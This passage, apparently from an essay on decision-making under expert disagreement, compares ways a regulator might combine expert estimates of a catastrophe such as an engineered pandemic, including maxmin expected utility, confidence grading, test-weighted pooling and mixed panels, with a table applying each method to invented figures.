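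The regulator's main problem is that a catastrophe has higher stakes than almost anything else she decides about. If the highest stakes always call for the largest set of probabilities, grading the groups has no effect on her decisions about AI takeover or engineered pandemics, and she is back to relying on the highest estimate. Hill's theory doesn't require the largest set. Under it, experts do the grading and policymakers choose the set, which is a value judgment about how cautious to be. But if she chose a smaller set, she would have to tell the public that she had left out some experts' estimates in a decision about millions of lives because she didn't trust them enough.

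If she requires unanimity instead of using maxmin expected utility, larger stakes make her less likely to act, because they enlarge her set of probabilities, and a larger set is more likely to contain an estimate on which the policy isn't worth it.

Graders may also mean different things by "high confidence". Hill's *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting* proposes a common scale to make different people's grades comparable. Without one, a cautious epidemiologist's "medium" might reflect better evidence than a bold virologist's "high".

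### How the methods decide the example

The table applies each method to the invented figures. The classical model's result assumes that the regulator could test only the virologists and epidemiologists on relevant questions, and that their scores gave the virologists three-quarters of the weight and the epidemiologists one-quarter.

| Method | Estimates in the set | Decision under maxmin expected utility |
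|---|---|---|
| Admit only virologists | 0.02% | Reject |
| Admit every group and everything between | 0.02% to 0.5% | Adopt |
| Ask each discipline about its own step, and keep every combination | 0.001% to 1% | Adopt |
| Ask about steps, and split attempts by attacker | At most 0.19% | Reject |
| Ask about steps, and trim by distance | 0.004% to 0.23% | Adopt, narrowly |
| Weight people by test results | 0.14% | Reject |
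| Grade by confidence, for a small decision | 0.03% | Reject |
| Grade by confidence, for a very large decision | 0.001% to 1% | Adopt |

The experts hold the same opinions in every row. The decisions differ because of how the regulator questions the experts and combines their answers. She should therefore choose a method before she sees the estimates, or she may be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer she wants.

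### A panel drawn from all the disciplines

All these methods keep the experts apart, so the regulator might do better to bring them together and ask about the whole event. A mixed panel can consider things that no single discipline covers, such as how the kind of attacker affects the spread of the disease, and routes that a chain omits, such as laboratory accidents. Combining many people's forecasts also usually improves accuracy, as it did in the 2022 tournament.

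But if a panel is asked only about the whole event, each member has to guess about subjects outside their own field, and members could agree for opposite reasons, like Laura and Ray. Experts' answers about a whole catastrophe also don't always fit their answers about its parts, as the forecasts of the tournament's biorisk experts showed. Discussion may not fix these problems. Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction, such as the Delphi method, can suffer from bad group dynamics. For example, a confident member may sway the others on a subject he knows nothing about.

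Nobody can score a panel or separate experts on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so the case for a panel depends on what it can do that separate experts can't. A panel is well placed to judge whether a virologist's high estimate and a security specialist's high estimate could both be true of the same attacker, but it is unlikely to improve the virologist's estimate of the step she specializes in.

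A regulator could use both. She would ask each discipline for a range on its own step, then have the mixed panel go through the extreme combinations and describe how each could come about. Before seeing the product of the ranges, each panel member would also privately estimate the probability of the whole event. If the panel's median were 0.3% and the middle of the product's range were 0.03%, she would ask the members to explain the tenfold difference. If they have in mind a route that the chain leaves out, she should add it. If they think the steps are more closely linked than she assumed, she should question the specialists again. If they can't explain the difference, she has little reason to prefer the panel's figure.
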